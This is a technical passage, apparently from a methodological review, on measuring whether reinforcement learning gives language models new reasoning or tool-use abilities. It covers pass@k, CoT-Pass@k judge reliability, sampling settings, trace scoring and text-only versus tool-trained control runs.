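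Guessability standards meant for single attempts are too loose when the untrained model is sampled many times. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates tasks from 0 to 3 for how easily an agent can guess the answers, and calls the problem minimal if guessing succeeds less than 10% of the time. But a guess that works 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

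Another remedy is to count only rollouts that show the behavior and also reach the correct answer. Suppose a model runs a code check in 5% of rollouts and, independently, guesses the correct answer in 0.1%. Both happen in 0.005% of rollouts, so the chance of at least one false success in 1,024 tries falls from 64% to 5%. This joint count suits a claim that the behavior lets the model solve new problems. For a claim that the behavior itself is new, the count of all rollouts that show it matters more, because a model can check its work and still get the answer wrong.

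The experimenter can also require a minimum share of successes. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its rollouts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 256, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.27%, so rare lucky successes strongly affect the score. On their mathematics tests with unfamiliar problem types, the starting checkpoint solved 14.9% of problems at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8, while a version trained with GRPO solved 22.7% and 12.0%.

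The threshold must be low enough to detect behaviors that the untrained model shows only occasionally. At τ = 0.2, a behavior in 5% of rollouts would count as absent, though RL could easily reinforce it. A much lower threshold would still exclude most lucky guesses. Guessing uniformly among the possible answers to an AIME problem gives at least one correct answer in 256 tries about 23% of the time, but three or more only about 0.2% of the time.

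### Checking the reasoning with CoT-Pass@k

The most direct way to avoid counting lucky guesses is to check the reasoning behind each correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a metric called CoT-Pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The metric uses the pass@k estimator but replaces c with the number of rollouts that have both a correct answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter language model judges the reasoning several times, and the paper reports results for requiring at least one approval, a majority, or all.

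Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that included many physics problems. They acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves and often found that the base model had reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

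The metric depends on the reliability of its judge, which a later audit gives reason to doubt. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and gave them to three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used. The judges accepted 92% to 98% of solutions in which a number in the middle of the reasoning had been changed, with no detectable difference from the undamaged ones. When only the final answer was wrong, the two larger judges accepted 18% and 34% of solutions. When the same wrong answer ran all the way through the reasoning, they accepted 25% and 54%. The judge from the original metric accepted 71% and 62% in these two cases, respectively.

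These judges seem to have rewarded agreement between reasoning and answer more than valid steps. They may have been right to pass some solutions because the altered numbers didn't matter to the argument, but that can't explain why the larger judges were more likely to pass a solution when the error was more widespread. The audit also found that CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points below Pass@64 for older models in the Qwen2.5 family and only 4.1 points below for newer ones. Wen and colleagues' result comes from the older family, where the metric does distinguish between models, though it's unclear how much of the difference reflects sounder reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone using such a metric publish how its judge responds to planted errors and report ordinary pass@k alongside it at more than one token limit.

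When the model uses tools, a script can do part of the check. The harness records what the interpreter printed, so the script can test whether the final answer matches the output, or whether the model revised its answer after a failed check. For a search agent, it can test whether any retrieved passage contains the answer. These tests don't establish that the whole argument is valid, but they don't depend on another model's judgment.

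### Choosing k, temperature and cost

The right number of rollouts per problem, k, depends on the claim. To bound how often a behavior occurs, the experimenter should use the largest k the budget allows, because lucky guesses at the answer don't affect that rate. To find out which problems a model can solve, the experimenter should keep k times the probability of a lucky guess well below 1, which for uniform guessing on AIME means dozens of rollouts rather than a thousand. In both cases, the experimenter should choose k before seeing the results and report the whole curve of results against k, since two curves that cross can support opposite conclusions at different values of k.

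The best temperature rises with k, the number of attempts, because a single attempt benefits from the model's most likely choices while many attempts benefit from variety. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A temperature that suits the trained model may lower the starting checkpoint's performance. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1, while the RL-trained model's stayed fairly stable.

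Sampling at a single temperature may not reveal everything a model can do. Wu and colleagues describe an AIME problem that Qwen3-4B solved twice in 1,024 rollouts at temperature 0.7, but none of its rollouts at 0.9 followed the reasoning the problem needed. Sampling across temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised the share of problems solved by an average of 7.3 points over four models and five benchmarks. With this method, the starting checkpoint solved about as many AIME 2025 problems as an RL-trained version, but the comparison favored the starting checkpoint because the trained model was sampled at only one temperature.

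For a claim about behavior, one of the sampling temperatures should be the one used in training, because RL reinforced rollouts sampled at that temperature. Yue and colleagues trained their own models at temperature 1.0 but tested at 0.6. Measuring a behavior at 0.6 could understate how often it occurred during training.

The same number of rollouts can take very different amounts of compute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the RL-trained model wrote about 6,500 tokens per response on AIME problems and the starting checkpoint about 3,250, so 256 attempts by the trained model used about as many tokens as 512 by the starting checkpoint would. For models that use tools, the comparison should also count tool calls, since a search agent may make six queries per question where another makes two. Comparing equal numbers of rollouts is right for testing whether a behavior could have appeared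 during RL, because training samples whole rollouts. To judge whether the training was worthwhile, the starting checkpoint should get enough extra rollouts to match the trained model's total use of tokens and tool calls.

The limit on each rollout also affects pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues raised the token limit from about 16,000 to about 64,000 for newer Qwen models, and pass@64 on AIME 2026 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, mostly because fewer responses were cut off. For agents, the number of permitted interactions has a similar effect, and Zhai and colleagues' PASS@(k,T) metric varies that number, T, along with k. If the starting checkpoint never solves a problem, the limit may have stopped it before it could finish.

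### Scoring the trained model's traces

Sampling takes a lot of compute when a behavior is very rare. An experimenter can instead feed a trace from the trained model to the starting checkpoint one token at a time and record the probability that the checkpoint gives to each next token. Only the tokens that the trained model generated should be scored, because tool outputs come from the interpreter or search engine. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version of this method to find where the base model's most likely token differs from the one that the trained model generated.

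Researchers often summarize the probabilities as perplexity. For a trace of N tokens y₁ to y_N written in response to a problem x,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean that it assigned the tokens lower probabilities on average. Yue and colleagues scored 16 responses from an RL-trained model on each of two AIME problems. The responses' perplexities under the starting checkpoint fell in the lower part of the range for the checkpoint's own responses, so they concluded that the checkpoint was highly likely to generate such responses itself. Two problems are weak evidence for such a general claim.

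Perplexity is an average per token, while the probability of sampling a trace is a product over all its tokens, so a long trace can have low perplexity and still be very improbable. A 500-token trace with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of 1.2^−500, or roughly 10^−40, and no feasible number of rollouts would reproduce it.

The average can also obscure the few tokens that matter. Suppose the starting checkpoint gives 996 tokens of a 1,000-token trace a probability of 0.95 each. The other four, which lead the model to write a check and act on its result, each get a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 1.08, compared with 1.05 if every token had a probability of 0.95, but the chance of sampling all four of those tokens is one in a trillion. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. The starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model had different top-ranked tokens at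 only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at just those positions, and sampling the rest from the starting checkpoint, recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy on AIME. *ReMiT* (2026) likewise reports modest differences in probability for most tokens and large ones for a small subset.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured the probability of both individual actions and complete traces for agents that work at a computer's command line. The trained agent's individual actions were fairly ordinary under the starting checkpoint, with an average negative log-probability of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the checkpoint's own actions. These differences added up over a complete successful trace, including the written reasoning, which was around 10^99 times as probable under the trained model as under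 the starting checkpoint (a log ratio of about 228). Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is how a trained agent can solve problems that the starting checkpoint misses in repeated sampling, even though the trained agent's individual actions are not consistently better.

However, a tiny probability for one exact trace does not show that the behavior is new. The starting checkpoint's own long traces are also very improbable, just as any particular order of a shuffled deck is. The relevant measure is the total probability of all traces that contain the behavior, which scoring one trace doesn't give. Part of a large ratio between the trained model's and the starting checkpoint's probabilities may also come from style. For example, Zhang and colleagues' trained model consistently began its responses with "Alright", which the starting checkpoint rarely did. Each such habit increases the ratio but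 is not evidence that the behavior is new.

A more informative test combines scoring with sampling. The experimenter cuts the trained model's trace just before the behavior begins, has the starting checkpoint continue from there many times, and counts how often the behavior follows. Zhu and colleagues did something close to this by placing both models in identical situations just after a planted error. On a multi-turn coding task, the trained model then succeeded 38.5% of the time and the starting checkpoint 22.9%. The starting checkpoint could therefore already recover from errors, and training made recovery more frequent. When the earlier text comes from the trained model, it may prompt the behavior, much as a worked demonstration would. A high rate then shows that the starting checkpoint can produce the behavior when given that text. Measuring how often it would do so on its own requires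 sampling from the original problem.

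## What high-k comparisons say about new and reweighted behavior

The best-known evidence that RL mostly reweights existing behavior comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared RL-trained models with their starting checkpoints at up to 1,024 rollouts per problem. None of the models could call a tool. The programming models wrote code for a grader to test but never saw it run, and the visual models received an image with each question. The results therefore concern reasoning in text and may not carry over to tool use.

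| Task | Starting checkpoints | RL-trained models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Their own run | MathVista, MathVision |

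On every benchmark, the RL-trained model did better at k = 1, but the starting checkpoint passed it as k rose into the tens or hundreds. For the 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, the starting checkpoint led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two stronger training recipes, led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but still fell behind at higher k. Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of this, because Yue and colleagues read the starting checkpoint's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

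They also plotted the success rate on each problem. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had low but nonzero rates. The number with a rate of zero also rose. On AIME 2024, the starting checkpoint solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Changing the training recipe made little difference. Across six RL algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed 42.6 to 43.9 points below the starting checkpoint's pass@256 on problems like those used in training. Drawing 32 training rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting checkpoint's, but this recovered only part of the loss.

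Yue and colleagues have softened the wording of their conclusion. In the paper's abstract, they say that current training "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they say that the gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary" and report very few problems that only the RL-trained model can solve. "Rarely" fits the data better, but they also repeat that the trained model is bounded by its base model, which would be false if even a few of those problems were real gains. They also report the same result for Magistral-medium, a model trained purely by RL that was near the frontier in mid-2025. Much stronger models have appeared since then.

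### Whether the method could have found new capability

A comparison that finds no new capability is informative only if it could have detected one. Yue and colleagues provide a positive case with a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained to imitate the stronger model's written reasoning. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the starting checkpoint's throughout, so pass@k can detect when training lets a model solve more problems.

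*The Invisible Leash* compares supervised training and RL by how many problems each gained and lost relative to the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 256 attempts per problem for each model. On the 675 problems of OlympiadBench, the supervised version gained 49 and lost 25, while the RL version gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, the supervised version gained 28 and lost 18, while the RL version gained 12 and lost 34. This fits the idea that outside solutions can teach a model what its own attempts do not contain, but the RL version also gained some problems, so the difference is one of degree.

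### The argument that RL can only reweight

An early version of *The Invisible Leash* presents the case for reweighting as a theorem. It defines a model's support as the set of correct solutions to which the model gives a probability above zero.

1. During RL, the model learns only from rollouts that it samples itself.
2. If the starting checkpoint gives a correct solution zero probability, that solution never appears in a rollout and never earns a reward.
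3. Training therefore cannot add the solution, and the trained model's support lies inside the starting checkpoint's.
4. As the number of rollouts grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the starting checkpoint's.

The condition in the second step never holds for a real language model, because the softmax function gives every token, and therefore every finite string, a positive probability. With unlimited rollouts, both models would eventually solve every problem that has a correct answer, and the fourth step would be trivially true because both would score 100%. The early version acknowledges this problem, and the current version no longer contains the theorem.

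However, the sampling settings can reduce a behavior's probability to exactly zero. Both studies used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only enough of the most likely tokens at each position to cover 95% of the probability. A token with a probability of 1% may then never appear. If training sampled without this cutoff, RL could reinforce a behavior that would seem absent in the test.

A version of the claim that applies to real models needs a threshold. The early version of *The Invisible Leash* proposes counting only solutions with a probability above some small number, such as 1 in 10,000. It then bounds the probability that one update can give to a solution y below the threshold:

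π′(y) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · e^β · (τ + √(2δ))

Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward, τ is the threshold, and δ limits how far the model had already moved from the starting checkpoint, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The bound is too loose to establish the paper's argument that rare solutions stay rare because γ, β and δ are usually small. Even with γ and β at zero, a δ of 0.01 would allow a solution with a probability below 1 in 10,000 to reach 14%. Once δ passes 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability.

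The current version proves nearly the opposite. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a correct response to one problem by a fixed factor and changes nothing else. Pass@k then cannot fall at any k, and a problem that was effectively unsolvable can become solvable in practice. For example, if the starting checkpoint succeeds once in 1,000 rollouts and training multiplies the odds by 9, the success rate becomes 0.9%, and the chance of solving the problem within 256 rollouts rises from 23% to 90%. A table of solved problems would probably show this as a gain in capability, although training only reweighted responses the model could already give.

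Even if a threshold argument about one problem were sound, it would leave out what the model learns from other problems. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward on one problem changes its behavior on the rest. RL can therefore make a behavior more likely on a prompt where no rollout has shown it, as in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles.

### Why the curves cross

If reweighting each problem separately cannot lower pass@k, shared parameters can still explain why the curves cross, since learning to do well on some problems can make a model worse at others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) studies this with a simplified model of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards that a program can check. In it, a language model chooses from the same fixed set of strategies for every problem, and RL shifts probability toward strategies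 with a higher average success rate. The probabilities must add up to 1, so other strategies become less likely.

Suppose 90% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 10% only by listing cases, and that the right strategy works half the time. A starting checkpoint that picks each strategy equally often has a pass@1 of 25% and solves practically every problem within 64 attempts. If RL makes it choose algebra 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to about 45%. But its success rate per attempt on the case-listing problems drops to 0.5%, so it solves only 27% of them within 64 attempts, and overall pass@64 falls to about 93%. The pass@k curves cross even though the trained model can still list cases and would solve practically every problem with several thousand attempts.

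Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the starting checkpoint must overtake the trained model at some k. Neither condition always holds. In one of Liu's examples, a third strategy is nearly as good as the specialist on two problems and better on the last, so shifting probability to it raises average success by 17 points without lowering success on any problem.

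Liu also concludes that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This follows from the setup, which fixes the strategies and their success rates in advance and lets RL change only how often the model picks each one. The theorem therefore shows how reweighting could produce crossing curves, but not whether a real training run produced a new strategy or made an existing one more reliable.

### Longer training on more varied tasks

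*ProRL* (2025) argues that earlier RL runs stopped too soon and concentrated on mathematics, where the starting models may already have had too much training. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. According to *The Invisible Leash*, the trained model improved markedly at high k on parts of Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles on which the starting checkpoint did poorly.

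*The Invisible Leash* re-tested the model and confirmed some of these gains. On a graph-coloring task with 20 vertices, the trained model succeeded on 88% of first attempts. The starting checkpoint succeeded on practically none and solved 41% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. The grader had often rejected the form of the starting checkpoint's answers, which favored the trained model, so the experimenters clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats. The gains remained on this task and two others.

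The results were worse outside the puzzles. Of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, language and factual recall, the prolonged run gained 36 and lost 163, with 2,048 or 8,192 attempts per question. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. Losses also exceeded gains for the other five RL-trained text models in the study, though for two of them (16 gained against 23 lost, and 83 against 104) the difference could easily be due to chance.

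Longer training alone does not seem to explain the gains on puzzles. *The Invisible Leash* followed another RL run from the same starting checkpoint and tested it on OlympiadBench with 256 attempts per problem. Between steps 30 and 300, problems gained relative to the starting checkpoint fell from 13 to 5, while problems lost rose from 22 to 61. Including the puzzles in the training data may have mattered more than the number of steps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

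Some of the published puzzle scores at the highest k also look inconsistent. On a true pass@k curve, each added attempt raises the score by no more than the one before. On the 20-vertex task, the starting checkpoint's score rose by 4 points between 512 and 1,024 attempts, so it should have risen by at most 8 between 1,024 and 2,048, but it rose by 36. Noise is unlikely to explain so large a jump, and the later points may come from a different batch or different settings.

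### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that the curves cross because pass@k counts correct answers that the starting checkpoint reached by bad reasoning. Their CoT-Pass@k results on the AIME tests support this, subject to the doubts about their judge.

They also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share p of rollouts reason soundly. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. On average, sound rollouts score (1 − p)(α − β) above this, and unsound ones score p(α − β) below it. If α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.05, sound rollouts score 0.76 above average and unsound ones 0.04 below. Training makes sound reasoning more common as long as p is above zero, so this explanation also describes reweighting.

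In their own training run, performance on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps, even when only solutions with sound reasoning counted. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the responses.

Wen and colleagues' results weaken the argument that crossing curves show RL taught nothing. But they don't establish that the starting checkpoint lacked the sound solutions, because a sample of 1,024 rollouts would usually miss a solution that the checkpoint finds once in 10,000. A gap can also close with more attempts or in another evaluation. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) as finding a persistent advantage for RL on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, with k up to 1,024. When *The Invisible Leash* tested the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model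 on that version at k = 2,048, the trained model solved 63.4% of the problems and its starting checkpoint solved 64.1%.

### Curriculum RL

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a teacher's worked solutions to give RL something to reinforce on problems where every rollout fails. They first sort training problems by how many attempts the current model needs to find a correct answer, up to 256. They then briefly train the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems, 10 that the model can solve only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it cannot solve within 256. After that, they run GRPO on a mix of problems that the model can sometimes solve and problems at or beyond its limit. They repeat this cycle three times, remeasuring the model's limit at the start of each round.

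Cai and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Their procedure raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting checkpoints, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This is the clearest improvement at high k among these replies, but RL did not produce it alone. As Cai and colleagues describe the procedure, the teacher's solutions may have introduced the missing methods, and RL then made them reliable. To credit RL with a new behavior, an experimenter would have to measure that behavior between the supervised step and GRPO in every round.

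### How small changes compound

Reweighting can also produce a strategy that was too rare in the starting checkpoint to find with any feasible number of samples. Suppose the strategy has 20 steps, and the starting checkpoint takes each one correctly with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It completes the strategy with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million rollouts. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model completes the strategy with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Making each step 1.8 times as likely has made the whole strategy about 127,000 times as likely. An experimenter would need about 3 million rollouts of the starting checkpoint to have a 95% chance of seeing the strategy at least once.

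An outcome reward could not easily produce this change from the 20-step problem alone. Even if all of the roughly 205,000 rollouts in 100 training steps of ToRL were attempts at this problem, the expected number of successes would be only 0.2. But suppose the training data also includes five-step problems that use the same skills. The starting checkpoint solves these about 3% of the time, often enough for RL to reinforce the steps. Once each step has a probability of 0.7, the 20-step strategy succeeds in 0.08% of rollouts, or about 160 times in 205,000, and RL can reinforce it directly.

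The graph-coloring results above would fit this pattern. If a correct coloring requires 20 independent correct choices, the starting checkpoint's 41% success within 1,024 attempts implies about 68% accuracy per choice, and the trained model's 88% on first attempts implies more than 99%. These figures are rough because real color choices are not independent and the problems vary in difficulty. *The Invisible Leash* suggests a similar explanation for this and other puzzles, that RL improves the coordination of skills the model already partly had, but does not test it. In their slides, Yue and colleagues also propose using varied training data to help models learn and combine skills progressively.

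An experimenter can test whether compounding explains a new strategy by having the starting checkpoint continue the trained model's traces from just before each step. If the starting checkpoint takes every step at a measurable rate, reweighting the steps could account for the strategy. If it never takes a particular step in thousands of continuations, that step may be new, and the claim of new behavior should cover only that step.

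Yue and colleagues' measurements have held up better than their explanation. *The Invisible Leash* also found that, at high k, ordinary RL usually makes a model stop solving more problems than it starts solving, although some puzzles are exceptions. But crossing curves do not imply that RL is limited to what the starting checkpoint can already do.

### Reading the shape of a curve

The re-test of the prolonged run contains all four common shapes. Each pair of scores in the table lists the starting checkpoint first and the trained model second.

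| Shape as k grows | Example | What it supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Power functions: 47% and 62% at k = 1, then 100% and 90% at k = 1,024 | Some problems became harder for the trained model | That the trained model gained no problems, or that it can never solve those it lost |
| Converging | Graph coloring: 14% and 100% at k = 1, then 100% each at k = 64 | The trained model mainly became more reliable on this test | That both models solve the problems in the same way |
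| Staying apart | A planning puzzle (boxnet): 29% and 44% at k = 2,048, then 35% and 49% at k = 16,384 | The trained model solves more problems within the tested number of attempts | That the starting checkpoint would never solve them |
| Widening | A grid puzzle (arc_1d): 1% and 4% at k = 1, then 20% and 50% at k = 32 | The trained model's advantage extends beyond its first attempt | That the trained model can do something new |

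A widening gap between pass@k scores is the easiest pattern to misread, because simple reweighting also produces one at first. If the starting checkpoint solves a problem in 0.1% of rollouts and the trained model solves it in 1%, the gap grows from 0.9 points at k = 1 to 70 points at about k = 255, then shrinks to less than 2 points by k = 4,096. An experiment that stopped at 256 attempts would show the gap widening but miss the later narrowing. On the grid puzzle, the gap narrowed from 30 points at k = 32 to 12 points at k = 1,024.

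Converging curves mean little when both models approach 100%, because the test has no harder problems left to separate them. A gap that persists below 100% is more informative, particularly if it remains stable over many doublings of k and the per-problem counts show the same problems being solved in separate batches.

All of these curves measure correct answers, so none of them alone can show that a model acquired a behavior such as checking its work with code. Showing that requires counting instances of the behavior.

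## Text-only training runs and separating the tool from the training

Papers on tool use often compare an RL-trained model that has an interpreter with a starting checkpoint that reasons in text. The models differ in both training and tool access, so either could explain a difference in accuracy. An experimenter can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of training and tool access.

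| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | S₀ | S₁ |
| RL-trained model | T₀, from a text-only RL run | T₁, from RL with the tool |

The tool effect before training is S₁ − S₀, the accuracy that an untrained model gains from having the tool. The training effect without the tool is T₀ − S₀. The interaction is the amount by which the tool helps more after training than before:

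interaction = (T₁ − T₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

If it is zero, the tool effect and the training effect add up. Suppose a paper reports 20% for the starting checkpoint in text, 35% after text-only RL, and 50% after RL with the tool. The interpretation of these results depends on S₁, which the paper does not report.

| Starting checkpoint with the tool (S₁) | Tool effect before training | Training effect without the tool | Interaction | What it suggests |
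|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 | 15 | +14 | The tool was almost useless until the model trained with it |
| 32% | 12 | 15 | +3 | Most of the tool's benefit was there before training |
| 45% | 25 | 15 | −10 | The tool helped less after training |

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. If the tool alone raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, and text-only RL alone does the same, adding both gains to the baseline would give an impossible 110%, so the interaction in percentage points has to be negative. Log-odds have no such ceiling. Each change multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4, so without an interaction, both together would multiply them by 16, which gives 94% accuracy. A trained model that scored 94% with the tool would therefore have an interaction of −16 percentage points but zero interaction in log-odds. A paper should say which scale it uses, particularly when accuracy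 is high.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, used log-odds to measure a related interaction. All their models had the tool, and they varied which tokens RL updated: only those in tool calls, only those in the reasoning, or both. They solved six equations for each question, but the interaction depends on only four of the models:

z(both) − z(tool calls only) − z(reasoning only) + z(starting checkpoint)

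where z is the log-odds of a correct answer. The result was mostly negative, so training both kinds of token together helped less than the separate gains would predict. But the negative values were concentrated on questions with high accuracy, where log-odds are hardest to estimate. If each partial training raised a question from 50% to 96%, the prediction for both would be 99.8%. Li, Yi and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, too few to distinguish 99.8% from 99% reliably.

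### Why switching the tool off is a different control

The easiest way to get a trained model without the tool is to switch off the tool-trained model's tool. This measures how much the model has come to depend on the tool, not what RL would have taught it without one. A model that uses an interpreter for arithmetic throughout training gets little practice at doing arithmetic in text. Suppose the tool-trained model in the example above falls from 50% to 20% when its interpreter is off. The tool then seems to be worth 30 points, but it is worth only 15 when compared with the text-only run at 35%.

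The way the experimenter disables the tool can also affect accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested untrained models with a prompt that described a tool for cropping and enlarging parts of an image, while the harness blocked its use. Average accuracy was 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 40.0% for Qwen3-VL, down from 48.4% and 53.0% with a prompt that didn't mention the tool. A tool-trained model tested this way could lose accuracy just because it was offered a tool that didn't work.

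Testing a tool-trained model without its tool can sometimes replace a separate training run without the tool. Ma and colleagues ran RL with no cropping tool and compared the resulting models with their tool-trained models, tested with no tool in the prompt. The scores were 64.4% and 63.6%, respectively, for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. The scores may be close because the models always see the whole image and can often answer without cropping. They may not be close for a model that relies on an interpreter for most of its calculations.

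The text-only RL run can also test whether a behavior requires training with the tool. A model without an interpreter can't check an answer by running code, so the behavior rate in the two no-tool conditions is zero by construction. But the experimenter can give the text-only-trained model the interpreter at test time and count how often it checks its answers with code. If it does so as often as the tool-trained model, the habit did not require practice with the tool.

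Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with RL on the same questions, with and without a cropping tool. Qwen2.5-VL had no specific training on the tool before RL. After RL without the tool, it had almost stopped calling the tool, while the version trained with the tool still called it and corrected some answers that way. RL on the same questions was therefore not enough to produce active tool use in this model. Qwen3-VL had learned the tool before its release, and the benefits and harms from its calls changed in much the same way with either kind of RL. A researcher who tracked only the tool-trained Qwen3-VL could have attributed these changes to practice with the tool.

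### What the two runs must share

The text-only RL run should start from the same checkpoint as the tool run and use the same problems, algorithm, reward, number of steps, rollouts per problem, temperature and token limit. Comparing the tool-trained model with someone else's text-only model is a poor substitute. Bai and colleagues tested three published text-only RL models of similar size on AIME 2024, and the models scored 18.3%, 18.8% and 31.3%. ToRL's model scored 37.9% in the same test, so its lead ranges from about 7 to 20 points depending on which text-only model it is compared with.

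Matching the reward means leaving out bonuses that a model can earn only by calling the tool. Ma and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that involved a tool call. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, which corrected more answers but also caused more errors on questions the model would have got right without it.

A text-only run cannot match a tool run in every respect. The prompts have to differ, because one of them must tell the model about the tool. Tool outputs also take up space in the rollout, but ToRL and Bai et al. both exclude them from the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to predict them. A rollout of 8,000 tokens that includes 1,000 tokens of tool output therefore trains the model on only 7,000. An experimenter can equalize the total tokens or the tokens the model wrote, but usually not both.

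The same token limit can also affect the two runs differently. On competition problems, Bai and colleagues' tool-trained model wrote about 1,700 tokens per response, while a model trained to reason at length in text wrote about 13,800. A limit that the tool-trained model never reaches may cut off many text responses, so the experimenter should report the share of truncated responses in each run.

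Tool calls also slow training. In ToRL, the average training step took 118 seconds when no tool calls were allowed and 237 seconds when one was allowed. A text-only run could therefore take about twice as many steps in the same time, although processors sit idle for part of the extra time while code runs. A sensible approach is to compare the runs at equal steps first, then continue the text-only run until it has used as much computation as the tool run. If the tool run still performs better, the difference in computation does not explain the gap.

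The tool can also change which problems the model learns from. Suppose the starting checkpoint solves a problem 1% of the time in text and 20% of the time with an interpreter. A group of 16 rollouts will include at least one success about 15% of the time in text and 97% of the time with the tool. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout fails, so this problem will usually contribute nothing to the text-only run.

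This difference is a real consequence of training with a tool, so the experimenter should not try to remove it. But it means a positive interaction could come from better general reasoning, learned on harder problems, instead of better tool use. If the tool-trained model beats the text-only-trained model even with its tool off, the tool run probably improved its general reasoning.

### What ToRL's comparison leaves open

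ToRL's larger model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 14 points above the text-only RL run. The test has 30 problems and the model answered each one once, so the lead is about four problems. It is unlikely to be luck, since the tool-trained model also led on the other four benchmarks and the smaller model led by 12 points on AIME. But the exact size of the lead is uncertain, because Bai and colleagues measured 37.9% for the same larger model when they averaged over 16 answers per problem.

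ToRL reports that its larger model averages 62.1% over five benchmarks, but the five scores average 56.1%. The model's lead over the best competing model with a complete set of scores is therefore 8.7 points, not 14.7.

ToRL does not report how the starting checkpoint performs with the interpreter. If the interpreter alone would have added 14 points to that checkpoint's score, the interaction is zero, and RL improved the model equally with and without the tool. If it would have added nothing, all 14 points depended on training with the tool. The closest available evidence is from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from the same family, which scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 without the interpreter and 26.7% with it. That 16.7-point gain is larger than 14, but the instruction-tuned model had already been through RL, so the starting checkpoint might gain much less.

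Text-only RL can account for most of the improvement that a paper attributes to tool training. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two models that reason at length before answering, with and without an interpreter, on the same 2,795 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

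| Model and test | Starting checkpoint, text | Text-only RL | RL with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 52.2 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
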